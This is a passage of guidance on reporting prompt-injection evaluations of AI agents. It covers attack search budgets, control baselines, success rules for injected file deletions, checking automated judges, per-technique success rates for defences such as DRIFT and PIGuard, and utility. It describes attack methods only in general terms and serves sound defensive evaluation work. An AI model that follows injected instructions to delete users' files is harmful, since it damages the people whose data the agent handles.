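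For the remaining cases, readers need to know the mutator, the scoring method, how much of the target's output and the defence the attacker could see, the query budget per case and the number of restarts. They also need the ASR at several points in the budget, because a large part of the successes in the agent-swarm study came after 150 queries.

The evaluator should run the same attack with the same budget against the undefended model and against a comparable defence, as Chen, Peng and colleagues did. These controls show whether the search can find triggers where they exist. If a fixed template succeeds against a control, that control is too easy, because a search that fails on anything harder could still pass it.

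The rule for what counts as success needs to be exact. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials under three rules. The average success rate was 1.21% when only deletions aimed at the protected directory counted, 12.9% when deletions aimed at a directory above it also counted, and 20.2% when any deletion counted. Leong had chosen only the first rule before collecting the data, and the revised paper of October 2026 no longer reports that figure alone. Automated judges also need to be checked against human labels. In the SecPO study, the official test for the text tasks looked for a particular word and wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 manually checked responses as successful attacks, often because the word appeared inside a longer one.

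Evaluations that report an overall attack success rate (ASR) should also report results for each type of goal and technique. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, one version of the DRIFT defence reduced the ASR of attacks on the agent's understanding of the user's goal to 2.4%, but another class of attack still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Damianakis and Psounis found that PIGuard lowered the ASR more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but MELON eliminated the largest share of distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

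The evaluator should report utility alongside each of these figures, measured both with and without an attack. The report should also give the model version and test dates, because Leong found that the success rate of a fixed attack on the same named model could change between test periods. If the evaluator publishes the code and all the candidates, or shares them privately with other evaluators if the triggers are dangerous, others could check the scoring and continue the search with a better mutator.
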